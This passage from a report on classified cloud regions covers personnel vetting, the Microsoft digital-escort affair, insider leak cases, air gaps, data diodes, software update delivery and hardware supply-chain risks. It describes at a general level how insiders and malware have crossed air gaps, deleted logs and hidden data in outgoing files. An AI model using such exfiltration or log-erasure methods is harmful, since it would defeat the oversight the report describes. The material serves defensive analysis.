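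An adjudicator then decides whether the person is eligible, using thirteen guidelines from the Director of National Intelligence. The concerns they cover include allegiance, foreign influence, money troubles, crime, drugs, alcohol, dishonesty and misuse of computer systems. Few findings disqualify anyone automatically. For example, an applicant who ran up debts during an illness and has been repaying them will probably pass.

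Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, also require a polygraph, in which an examiner records breathing, pulse and sweating while asking about espionage and sometimes crime and drugs. The scientific case for this is weak. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees of whom ten were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people, and the agency would have no easy way to tell the spies from the innocent. Polygraphs sometimes lead people to confess, and they may deter some applicants, but passing one is weak evidence that a particular technician can be trusted.

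Until the early 2020s, the government reinvestigated people with clearances every few years. It has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, which GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) describes as ongoing automated checks of public and government records. An arrest, for instance, generates an alert that an investigator follows up. This is clearly better than waiting five years to learn about the arrest, but the checks can only find things that leave a record.

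### Processing times and the cleared population

DCSA's latest figures for contractors' employees, from the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, put the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance at about eight months. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, gives the breakdown:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
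| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

These averages include every case, whereas the government used to report only the fastest 90 percent. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* still used the old method for the same quarter, and it reported that investigations for the group that includes Top Secret took 60 days. If contractors' cases resemble the rest, investigations for the slowest tenth must average around 430 days. A quarter earlier, the council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* had announced the fastest investigations in over a decade.

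Older figures are even less reliable. GAO checked a sample of the timeliness data that agencies sent to ODNI and found 86 percent of it inaccurate, mostly because of a faulty calculation method. Many of the figures that Congress and the public received between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait.

DCSA's queue of pending investigations is also growing again, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter. Part of the increase comes from continuous vetting, since alerts that needed a proper investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in that quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Contractors complained to DCSA that they have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and that some of the people flagged keep working in trusted positions in the meantime.

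A company can avoid most of the delay by hiring someone who already has a clearance. Within the Defense Department, DCSA takes up to two days to approve the transfer of a clearance. This gives companies a strong reason to prioritize clearance over technical skill when hiring.

GAO counted about 5.4 million people who were eligible for classified access or a sensitive position in October 2022, although many of them had no current access to classified information. Roughly 984,000 of the people DCSA has enrolled in continuous vetting are contractors. The number of people who work in classified cloud regions is not public.

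### Running a region day to day

Oracle runs its classified regions from Cloud Network Operations Centers, where employees with the highest levels of clearance work around the clock. They track faults and customer requests in ticketing systems on the classified networks, so reports about failing servers don't pass through the company's ordinary email. Microsoft also offers support from cleared staff to eligible customers of its Secret regions.

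Engineers in an operations center can do most of their work without entering a server hall. A company can therefore give passwords only to the administrators who log in to the machines, and rack keys only to the technicians who repair them. An employee who wanted to steal data would then often need help from someone in the other group. This arrangement is sensible, but Oracle and Microsoft do not mention it in their public descriptions.

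Administrators need the closest supervision. They have privileged access, meaning accounts that can change how a system works, give other people access and sometimes erase the record of what happened. The traditional safeguard is two-person integrity, the rule that nobody may be alone with a protected asset. In a server hall, this means two people go in together, and for administrators it can mean that one person proposes a command and another approves it. The rule works only if the second person understands what the first is doing and the two are unlikely to conspire. It also roughly doubles the labor for the tasks it covers, so companies have a reason to apply it to few tasks.

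Specialists without clearances sometimes have to come in, for example to repair a chiller or an unusual piece of network equipment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, recommends that a cleared employee escort them. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, NIST's guidelines also call for the escort to be "technically qualified." The escort has to keep the visitor from seeing classified information or reaching it electronically, which is much harder for someone who can't tell a diagnostic tool from a recording device.

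A commercial data center can send a failed drive back to the manufacturer for a refund or a diagnosis, but a failed drive from a classified region may still hold secrets, and staff can't reliably wipe it. The NSA's rules therefore call for physical destruction, which for solid-state drives means grinding them into particles about two millimeters across. Circuit boards and network cards can also contain small chips that keep data without power, so operators have to destroy these parts, clear them by an approved method or keep them on site. Operators also have to record each removal, because a drive listed as destroyed is easier to steal than one in service.

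### Digital escorts at the Defense Department

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud. The department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. The engineers in China did not qualify, so the company hired Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to enter their commands for them.

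When an engineer in China took on a support request, an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the job and sent commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's system. A team of about 50 escorts at one contractor, Insight Global, handled hundreds of these exchanges each month.

The escorts often could not judge what they were pasting. Insight Global advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills preferred but not required. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He still defended the system because it provided a recording and a witness, and he thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited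 range of systems. Microsoft also cited other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox. These may well have caught some attacks, but the company would not explain how Lockbox works.

The work involved Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. DISA told ProPublica that the department uses escorts "in select unclassified environments". On the public evidence, the engineers in China did not work on the Secret cloud at IL6, so the affair does not show that foreigners have operated a classified region. ProPublica later found that Microsoft used a similar system in a cloud for civilian agencies.

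Microsoft used escorts mainly to save money. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, recalled that defense officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly, which is the approach used in the classified regions. He considered this too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

The government had several chances to notice. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts when it applied for authorization, but a security plan obtained by ProPublica did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. In 2024 a former Insight Global contractor, Tom Schiller, reported his concerns to a Defense Department hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case and referred it to management. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, said a year later that he probably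 should have known about the practice.

Once the story was public, the changes came quickly. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China for the department's cloud. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern, ordered a third-party audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised anything, according to ProPublica. New rules followed in September. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) describes three requirements:

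- Foreign staff must come from "non-adversarial countries".
- Escorts must be technically qualified in the system they give access to.
- Companies must keep logs that identify the escort, the engineer and the engineer's country, along with the commands they ran.

Hegseth first wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain the department's systems, as ProPublica reported in July. The September rules are looser and probably more realistic. Their requirement that escorts have technical skill matters more than their list of countries, because an unqualified escort would be no better at spotting sabotage by an engineer in Ireland than by one in a listed country. The NIST guidelines for on-site maintenance already called for qualified escorts, so the department was partly restoring a requirement that Microsoft's version had dropped.

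It is still unclear whether anyone exploited the system. Former intelligence officials called it an obvious opportunity for spies, but ProPublica found no attack that used it. The clearest failure was in oversight. The company complied on paper with a personnel rule, even though the people with clearances were on a different continent from those with the knowledge.

### Cleared people who took secrets

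Many of the most damaging recent leaks came from people who had passed government vetting, and a notable number of them worked in IT.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii who had worked as a systems administrator, gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret documents that he had copied and carried out. Administrators routinely moved files between systems without needing anyone else's approval. The NSA responded with a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number sharply. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users and did not consistently lock server racks in its data centers. The NSA still had these problems three years after the leak, so a cloud company may have them too.

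Joshua Schulte's theft of the CIA's hacking tools is the closest case to a theft from a classified cloud region, because he took them from a network with no connection to the internet. Schulte was a CIA programmer with administrator rights on that network. After he fell out with colleagues, managers removed some of his rights, but he still had another means of access. In April 2016 he restored a server to a state saved before they removed those rights, copied backups and deleted logs. The CIA learned of the loss when WikiLeaks began to publish the material in March 2017. An internal task force found shared administrator passwords, no effective controls on removable media and too little monitoring of users. It also acknowledged that the CIA might never have noticed if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it. The task force called for tighter controls, but little is public about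 what the agency changed.

Abraham Lemma had similar freedom to move data. He was an IT contractor who had worked for the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. ClearanceJobs (2023) reported that his job at State let him transfer information from classified to unclassified systems and write it to discs and USB drives. He copied text from at least 85 intelligence reports, many on portals outside his own department, according to an FBI affidavit quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State Department IT administrator indicted on charges of leaking intelligence reports*. The Justice Department alleged in 2023 that he also deleted the classification markings. He pleaded guilty on November 3, 2026 to conspiring to pass national defense information to Ethiopia, according to the department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor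 Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026).

The State Department's insider-risk program did not catch him. According to PBS, officials found him during a 60-day security review prompted by someone else's leak. By then he had been conspiring with Ethiopian officials for about two years. The department promised to carry out the review's recommendations.

Jack Teixeira's leak prompted the review. He maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, a job that required a Top Secret clearance and gave him access to a network containing reports he had no reason to read. He shared some of them with friends on Discord, a chat service. Superiors had caught him looking at intelligence and told him to stop, but an Air Force investigation found that some failed to report what they knew. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The Pentagon told its components to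 check who needed access, appoint officers to track Top Secret material, and plan for detecting phones in secure rooms.

Prosecutors describe a similar problem at the CIA three years later. On October 23, 2026, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a systems integration contractor with a Top Secret clearance and SCI access. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) quotes an official's allegation that Brinksman "reached far outside his own duties" and gave secrets to a romantic partner, who published them. These are only allegations, and his public defender declined to comment. The Khaleej Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026) reports that the FBI's affidavit relies partly on database access logs and badge records and ties him to at least five articles in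 2026. If the charges are true, the systems recorded what he opened but did not stop him in time.

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency division that looks for insider threats. He copied classified information by hand from his screen into a notebook and hid some of the notes in his socks and lunchbox, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. He had emailed a friendly foreign government to offer the information, but an undercover FBI agent replied. The FBI had begun its operation after a tip, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. A court is due to sentence him in January 2027.

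Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer who had held a Top Secret clearance for many years, allegedly carried printed reports out of a SCIF between October 2025 and January 2026 and gave them to a reporter. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention* sets out the charges. He once took a screenshot of a report, pasted it into a Word document and printed that, according to the FBI affidavit cited in The Independent's *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case*. He has pleaded not guilty, and a judge released him under strict conditions until his trial, set for February, according to Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026). Any changes his workplace or Laatsch's has made since are not public. The obvious remedies are limits on printing and searches at the exit, but thorough searches of every employee's clothing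 are hard to sustain for years.

### What vetting screens out

Vetting works best against applicants with warning signs in their past, such as serious criminal records, hidden foreign contacts or debts they can't explain. The citizenship requirement also makes operators harder for foreign governments to coerce, which background checks cannot do. A Chinese engineer in China would find it very hard to refuse a request from the security services, whereas an American operator can refuse, report the approach and stay out of reach of China's police. Clearance holders also face long prison sentences if they are caught spying. Lemma, for example, has agreed to a sentence of between 10 and almost 22 years.

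Initial screening is much weaker against motives that an applicant hides or develops later. Schulte had a grudge against colleagues, and Teixeira wanted to impress his friends. Prosecutors say Perez-Lugones wanted to get back at the administration after decades of cleared work. A credit check would not have revealed these motives. Screening can also fail almost immediately. Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for less than four weeks in 2022 and later admitted trying to pass secrets to Russia, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage*.

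These cases are few compared with the more than five million eligible people, which suggests that betrayal is rare. We can't tell how rare, because a careful spy who never contacts a journalist or an undercover agent may not appear in any court record. Where the public knows how a case began, it usually began with a tip, a publication or an unrelated review. None of the accounts credits a continuous-vetting alert, though such alerts may have removed other people before they did any harm, and those successes would rarely make the news.

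A cloud region therefore needs controls that still work when a cleared administrator turns hostile. Schulte's theft is the best guide to these controls: no shared passwords, no way for one person to restore old access rights, no unsupervised use of removable media, and logs that administrators cannot delete. They would do little to prevent a leak like Laatsch's, since anyone allowed to read a page can copy it into a notebook or remember it. They should be much more effective at protecting data that is too large to write down.

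## How the network is isolated and how software and data get in and out

Data too large to write down can leave a classified region only over a network link or on a storage device, and the air gap is supposed to control both. The air gap also blocks most of the updates, fault reports and outside help that a commercial cloud depends on, so providers have had to build controlled ways across it.

### What the regions are cut off from

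Data can cross an air gap only on removable media, such as discs and USB drives, or through a specially approved transfer system, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019). Oracle also keeps its classified regions off its own internal networks, so an intruder who takes over a laptop at Oracle's headquarters can't use it to reach them directly.

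The regions do connect to large government networks. Doug Cossa, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, told a conference covered by Breaking Defense that more than a million people use JWICS, the Top Secret network. At the Secret level, DISA had moved about 200,000 people to a classified version of Microsoft's office software by February 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *New DISA System Secures Cross-Domain Data Transfer*. The air gap blocks direct access from the internet, but someone who gets control of one computer on these networks may still be able to send traffic to the region.

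How well the agencies run these networks therefore affects the regions' security. Cossa told Federal News Network that his agency was replacing old routers, switches and encryptors on JWICS, and that it had inspected connected local networks several dozen times in a year. Inspectors look at user accounts, patching and how well each site watches for insider threats. Cossa acknowledged that classified networks had traditionally checked whether users had the right clearance, but not whether they needed a particular piece of information. Jack Teixeira exploited this weakness. To fix it, agencies need to label their data consistently, which Cossa expected to take some time.

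Traffic between sites needs encryption, because the cables usually leave guarded property. At each end of a long-distance link, operators install an encryptor that the NSA has approved for classified traffic. Someone who taps the line gets only encrypted data and can see roughly how much is passing and when. Over short distances, such as between two buildings on one campus, operators can instead send classified data unencrypted through a protected distribution system. This is a cable in sealed conduit or with alarms along its length, which staff inspect for tampering.

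Customers connect over private lines such as AWS Direct Connect and Microsoft's ExpressRoute, the latter named in *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. A private line bypasses the public internet but does not by itself encrypt the traffic. The providers don't publish which combination of encryptors and protected cables they use.

### Data diodes and guards

A cross-domain solution is a controlled device or process that moves data between networks of different classification. The less trusted network is called the low side and the more trusted one the high side. Even carrying a disc between two computers counts as a cross-domain solution, according to slides by Bachicha, who leads cross-domain work at Sandia National Laboratories. The NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office oversees cross-domain technology across the US government.

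A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in one direction only. A common design uses a single strand of optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other (AWS, 2024). The receiving end has no part that can send light back down the fiber, so even an attacker who controls the computers on both sides can't reverse the flow.

A receiving computer normally confirms that a file has arrived and requests any missing pieces, but a data diode provides no delivery acknowledgement, as OPSWAT's *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)* explains. The sender therefore has to add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair errors, or send the file more than once. Software on the high side can check that the file is complete, but it can't report the result to the sender.

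For two-way traffic, agencies use a guard, which is a server with a hardened operating system and a separate network card for each side. It checks everything against a set of rules and blocks whatever it does not recognize. A guard is more flexible than a diode but relies on complicated software, which may have bugs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends building a two-way connection from two physically separate one-way paths. Each path can then have its own filters, mainly to stop malware on the way in and leaks on the way out.

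American requirements have moved the same way under an NSA program called Raise the Bar. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ*, all traffic to or from a high-threat network such as the internet must now pass through a one-way hardware device, or diode. Owl sells diodes, but CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information center, also lists separate technical requirements for them among the NSA's governing documents.

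Local managers can't approve these connections on their own. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8540.01* (2015), the system needs its usual authorization, and a designated official must also decide whether to accept the risk on behalf of the whole department. This is sensible because a badly configured guard endangers everyone on the high-side network. The Army has centralized the decision further for cloud transfer services. The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) makes one Army agency the sole provider, and units that use anything else risk immediately losing their authorization to operate. The policy excludes JWICS and special access programs, so it shows how the Army handles Secret data but not Top Secret data.

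### How an update reaches a Top Secret region

No provider has published its whole delivery process, but product documents and government guidance show roughly how it works.

When a developer at a cloud company fixes a bug in a storage service, the fix goes into an ordinary code repository on an unclassified network, where colleagues review it and automated tests check it. The company will probably install it in some commercial regions first, so that the worst faults appear there.

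Scanners then check the code for malware and known vulnerabilities. OPSWAT's *Cross Domain Transfer* describes a setup that does this on the low side, before a one-way transfer to a repository on the high side. The transfer also needs approval, which can be automatic for routine files that come from an expected source and match rules officials have already accepted. Anything unusual should go to a person who understands the material.

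AWS customers can then send the file across using a service called AWS Diode, which picks it up from cloud storage on one side and delivers it to the other. Diode can carry compiled code, meaning programs that are ready to run, but AWS does not specify whether its own updates take this route. Oracle uses an internal cross-domain service to bring in its cloud software updates from lower-classification networks.

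Filters are less useful for software than for documents. A filter can take a text document apart, discard anything suspicious and build a clean copy with the same words, which often destroys hidden malware without anyone finding it. It can't do this to a compiled program, because changing the program may break it and will invalidate its digital signature (a code that shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since). The operators therefore depend heavily on the signature and the security of the place where the company built the program.

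The weakness of relying on signatures became obvious in 2020, when investigators found that Russian intelligence had planted a back door in updates from the software company SolarWinds. The updates carried valid signatures because the attackers had added the back door before the company signed them. The same method could get malicious code into a classified region, but the air gap would still make it much harder for the attackers to send the code instructions or receive stolen data.

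Once the update is inside, software checks its signature and cleared engineers test the update again. The earlier tests aren't enough, because the classified region may lack a service that the new code needs, and an installer that tries to download a component from the internet will fail. The engineers then deploy the update, presumably to one part of the region at a time so that a bad release doesn't stop the whole region.

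Some of these systems are recent even at the Secret level. According to AFCEA, DISA's software engineers set out to build a shared "software factory", a set of tools for writing, testing and releasing programs, because SIPRNet had none that the whole department could use. Until 2025, users often moved files from the unclassified side by burning CDs. Mohseni (2025) announced in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that the factory could now use AWS's cross-domain service to transfer software from IL5 to IL6. Little is public about how often Top Secret programs still use discs.

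### Why it is harder to get fault reports out

Moving a file can damage the region on the way in or disclose secrets on the way out, and nobody can recall a file once it has left. Oracle lets data leave its classified regions only with the customer's authorization and after "sanitization", the removal of anything that must stay inside.

Logs and crash reports are hard to sanitize. A log may include user names, file names or the text of a search, any of which could reveal what an agency is working on. A crash report can contain a copy of whatever was in the computer's memory at the time. Searching for forbidden words will catch some accidental leaks, but an insider or malware can hide data inside harmless-looking content in practically unlimited ways. The Australian Cyber Security Centre concludes that a system handling complicated files can reduce how much data can be hidden this way but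 is unlikely to prevent it entirely. People are also unreliable at spotting hidden content, and they do worse as the volume grows.

Return paths also make incoming malware more useful to a spy, because the malware can try to send out stolen data disguised as a fault report. Without a return path, it can still disrupt the region but has no network route for sending anything out.

An operator can reduce the risk of leaks by allowing out only short messages in a fixed format, such as an error code and a software version. A filter can check every field in these messages, which it can't do with free text. But a developer often needs more than an error code to find a bug. Cleared engineers may have to reproduce the fault with invented data and describe it to the developer outside, which takes much longer than sending the log. The capacity of an outgoing link matters even more for model weights,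 because the files are so large.

The engineer who wrote a service can log in from home during an outage in a commercial region, but in a classified region he can help only by traveling to a cleared site, if he has a clearance, or by advising someone already inside. The Australian guidance warns against ever accessing a classified high-side system from a low-side computer, because the untrusted computer could record the screen or enter its own commands. With the right equipment, a cleared employee can safely do the reverse and view a low-side system from a high-side computer.

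### How outside vendors bring in their products

Much of the software customers want to run comes from companies other than the cloud provider. These companies have to show that their software meets ICD 503, IL6 or the rules for special access programs, and they need people with security clearances in an accredited room to install and maintain it.

AWS says complex security rules cause delays of 18 to 24 months in many cases. It has extended a program that helps vendors with compliance to its Secret and Top Secret clouds, starting with six partners for classified work. Some prepare documents or advise on authorization, and one, Second Front, runs a platform that the government has already authorized. Vendors that put their products on this platform can rely on its approved controls instead of documenting everything themselves. AWS claims Second Front cuts the timeline from years to weeks.

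For vendors too, preparing the room can be the slower part of getting access. When AWS announced a partnership with Westway, a company that rents out accredited workspaces, it estimated that the traditional route to a classified environment can take more than three years, including construction, accreditation and network approval. Westway's rooms meet ICD 705 and are already connected to AWS's Top Secret cloud, so an approved company can supposedly start within weeks. The rooms are in Virginia, St. Louis and Aurora, Colorado.

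AWS and its partners profit from faster access, and AWS gives no case-by-case figures for these savings. Sharing rooms and platforms is still a good idea, because it is wasteful for every small vendor to build its own SCIF or document the same controls. But sharing also concentrates risk, since a spy who corrupts a platform that serves many vendors may reach many products at once.

### Fewer services and slower updates

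Classified regions have gained services steadily but still have far fewer than commercial clouds. AWS and Microsoft each advertise more than 200 products in their commercial clouds. AWS (2018) announced 11 more accredited services for its Secret Region in the year after launch. Microsoft had more than 35 services in Azure Government Secret when it announced a third region there. By June 2022, its IL6 authorization covered more than 60, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret expands DoD IL6 services, receives highest level information categorization* (2022).

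Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists about two dozen components. This total isn't directly comparable with other companies' totals, because one company may count as a single service what another counts as three. Authorization doesn't guarantee that a service is available, and Microsoft tells customers to ask their account representative.

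An individual service can reach the Secret Region several years after its commercial launch. AWS DataSync, which copies files between storage systems, launched commercially in November 2018 and reached the Secret Region in May 2025. AWS Network Firewall launched commercially in November 2020, but AWS (2025) did not announce it for the Secret Region until August 2025, almost five years later. Customers there had to use other firewalls in the meantime. These two examples don't establish an average delay, and AWS may have put other services first because customers wanted them more.

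Security patches reach an air-gapped region by much the same route as new features, and there is no good public figure for how long they take. The region can tolerate some delay because most attackers who learn of a flaw have no way to reach the region. But a network with a million users probably has some hostile or compromised ones, who could exploit a flaw that commercial regions fixed weeks earlier. Rushing patches is also risky, because routine maintenance and patching give attackers a chance to get something across the gap. A sensible operator would have a fast route for urgent patches and still check each patch's signature.

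### How attackers have crossed air gaps

In 2008 a worm on a USB flash drive infected a laptop at a US military base in the Middle East. It spread through US Central Command's network to classified and unclassified systems, and the Pentagon took nearly a year to remove it, according to Guri (2018). The size of the classified systems made the cleanup slow. The case is relevant to classified regions because they connect to American military networks of this kind.

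Stuxnet also got in on removable media. The worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* reports that operatives inserted a USB device into a target computer. The security company Symantec traced early infections to five Iranian organizations, so the worm may have reached the plant through suppliers. Stealing data is harder than this kind of sabotage because the thief must also get the data back across the gap.

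ESET (2021), a security company, reviewed all 17 sets of malware then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All were for espionage, and all used USB drives to carry data in and out. ESET found no case, even a suspected one, of malware getting data out through covert physical signals such as sound or light, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021), the company's news site. This partly supports the contractors who would rather spend money on countering insiders and cyberattacks than on more shielding. The support is limited because a spy who passively picks up stray signals from outside a building needs no malware and leaves nothing for ESET to find.

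Every set of malware in the survey attacked Windows. Cloud servers often run Linux and sit in locked halls where nobody needs to plug in a personal drive, so the regions are probably harder targets than most of the malware's victims were. Their customers' offices are more exposed, since many government employees use Windows desktops. The survey covers only attacks that someone discovered, and operators of classified networks have good reasons not to publicize attacks on them.

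Governments have kept using this method since 2021. GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean campaign that used removable media to pass commands and information between isolated systems. Five of the campaign's six tools were new to researchers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*.

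Air gaps are still useful. In TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn’t enough*, an ESET researcher said that breaching one is "much more resource-intensive" than breaking into a system on the internet, and that only advanced hacking groups had built tools for it. An air gap therefore keeps out most criminals and makes spies work harder. Against a capable state, it also needs strict control of removable media and of the people who carry it. Joshua Schulte, for example, already had access to the CIA's isolated network, so he needed no malware to cross the gap.

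Other intruders have started by breaking into a less guarded system. Trend Micro found that a hacking group had moved from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes spies who got in through internet-connected systems and stayed for up to ten years in networks that had no direct internet connection. Those networks weren't truly air-gapped, because a chain of connections led to them from outside. A classified region could have the same problem if a customer secretly or carelessly connected its own network to something less secure, and the Pentagon can't rely on AWS to notice an unauthorized connection in a contractor's building.

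## Where the hardware comes from and how it is checked

An air gap is little help against a server that a spy altered before it arrived. To keep such machines out, a cloud company can give a classified region an "isolated supply chain", a loose term that can cover several measures:

- buying the region's equipment separately from the rest of the company's
- using only suppliers that the government or the company has screened
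- controlling how the equipment travels and where it waits
- inspecting it on arrival
- destroying old parts on site

The isolation of a classified cloud region does not require separate factories and begins only once somebody has bought the equipment. By then a processor has passed through several companies and countries. The cloud providers publish very little about which measures they use to check the hardware.

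### The same chips as everyone else

Amazon's first Top Secret region essentially replicated its public cloud, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017). As it expands its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, Amazon plans to offer government customers its own Trainium AI chips and Nvidia's equipment, both of which it also rents to commercial customers.

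Amazon didn't say in its announcement where the hardware comes from. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the main chips for both Trainium and Nvidia's accelerators, mostly in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that goes next to them. The government's Trusted Foundry program accredits chipmakers for sensitive work, but it is not known to produce any of these accelerators. Agencies probably buy too few chips to justify an advanced factory of their own.

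Taiwanese contractors also assemble many of the servers, and until recently they did much of this work in China. Data Center Dynamics reported that Quanta, Foxconn and Inventec were moving data center server production out of the country during the first Trump administration's trade dispute with Beijing. Microsoft has since told suppliers to source at least 80% of its server components outside China, according to a Nikkei report relayed by TrendForce. AWS is moving server production too, and Google is expanding in Thailand. Semafor's *Microsoft to move most of hardware manufacturing outside of China* (2025) attributes these moves to fear that Washington or Beijing will restrict production. So the companies are moving mainly to protect their deliveries, and any protection against spies is a side benefit.

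### What the rules can keep out

The main directive for intelligence agencies is ICD 731, ODNI's *Supply Chain Risk Management*, which covers products and services from design to destruction. The Federation of American Scientists explained that the directive is needed because agencies use commercial products that may come from abroad, so a foreign government could reach the agencies through their suppliers.

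An agency first uses ODNI's *Supply Chain Criticality Assessments* standard to decide which purchases are critical to its mission. It then investigates the supplier, including subcontractors and any smaller vendors it has identified, under ODNI's *Supply Chain Threat Assessments* (2016). It also has to consider the product's weaknesses and how much harm a compromise would do. If the risk is too high, the agency can exclude the supplier from bidding for information technology contracts, and it may limit disclosure of the exclusion to protect national security.

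This process should work well against a company with known links to a foreign intelligence service, but it is much less likely to detect one bribed engineer at an otherwise honest company. Excluding a supplier is also realistic only if another company makes the product, and very few companies make advanced AI accelerators. ODNI requires agencies to review each assessment at least every two years, but Nvidia now releases a new generation of accelerators roughly every year, so a review can easily be a generation behind.

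The Pentagon has a similar policy, DoD Instruction 5200.44, meant to stop foreign intelligence services, terrorists and others from sabotaging or subverting the critical parts of military systems. It combines supply-chain checks with counterintelligence and engineering, which is sensible because engineers can sometimes design a system to limit the damage from one bad component.

Other rules ban particular companies. Section 889 of a 2018 defense law stops federal agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and from contracting with firms that use it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that it considers a security risk, and listed products can't get the radio-frequency authorization that nearly all electronics need for sale in the United States. Since October 13, 2026, the ban has also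 applied to other companies' products that contain certain chips or other "logic-bearing" components from a listed company. The FCC blocked two products within weeks because they contained parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). There is no central list of all the entities whose components can trigger the ban, so some manufacturers will probably miss one.

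A ban on listed companies is simple to apply, but it does not protect against unlisted suppliers or approved ones that a foreign intelligence service has penetrated.

The government, through DCSA, also checks whether companies with classified contracts are under foreign ownership, control or influence. It can require safeguards, such as a board of cleared Americans, to keep a foreign parent company from accessing classified information. This review covers contractors such as Amazon and Oracle, but not the companies that make their power supplies. For suppliers, NIST's catalog of security controls, which federal systems draw on, recommends checking both their foreign ties and their ability to assess their own suppliers. The government's knowledge of the lower tiers therefore depends largely on what the companies above them have found out.

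### One server's route to the rack

The earliest a state can alter a server is while its chips are being designed or manufactured. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a back door that bypasses every other protection. Such a back door would also be extremely hard to find, because an advanced accelerator has many billions of transistors. Ordinary factory testing already misses some accidental faults that make chips silently give wrong answers, so it will probably also miss a deliberate flaw that only a secret input can activate.

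Next, a contract manufacturer mounts the chips on a circuit board and builds the server. A worker could add a component or replace one with a counterfeit. This is easier to detect than a change inside a chip, because an inspector can X-ray the board and compare it with a reference copy. But the reference must be trustworthy, and if the manufacturer altered every board, the reference would contain the same change.

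The factory also installs firmware, the low-level software that components run. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, draft of July 2026) ranks attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software often can't inspect it, and malicious code there can survive after staff reinstall the operating system and replace the disk.

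The baseboard management controller receives particular attention. It is a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. It has its own network connection, works independently of the operating system, and can install firmware and change how the machine starts. An attacker who takes over the controller can therefore alter the start-up software (UEFI) and, through it, everything that loads afterward. In a classified region, the air gap should keep outsiders off the management network, but a hostile administrator or malware that reached that network might be able to attack many servers at once.

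The usual defense is a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks firmware before the server runs it. The large cloud companies design their own versions, such as Google's Titan chip. These are good at catching firmware that was changed after the manufacturer signed it. They don't help if an attacker changed the code before it was signed, as happened with SolarWinds' software updates, or if the checking chip is compromised.

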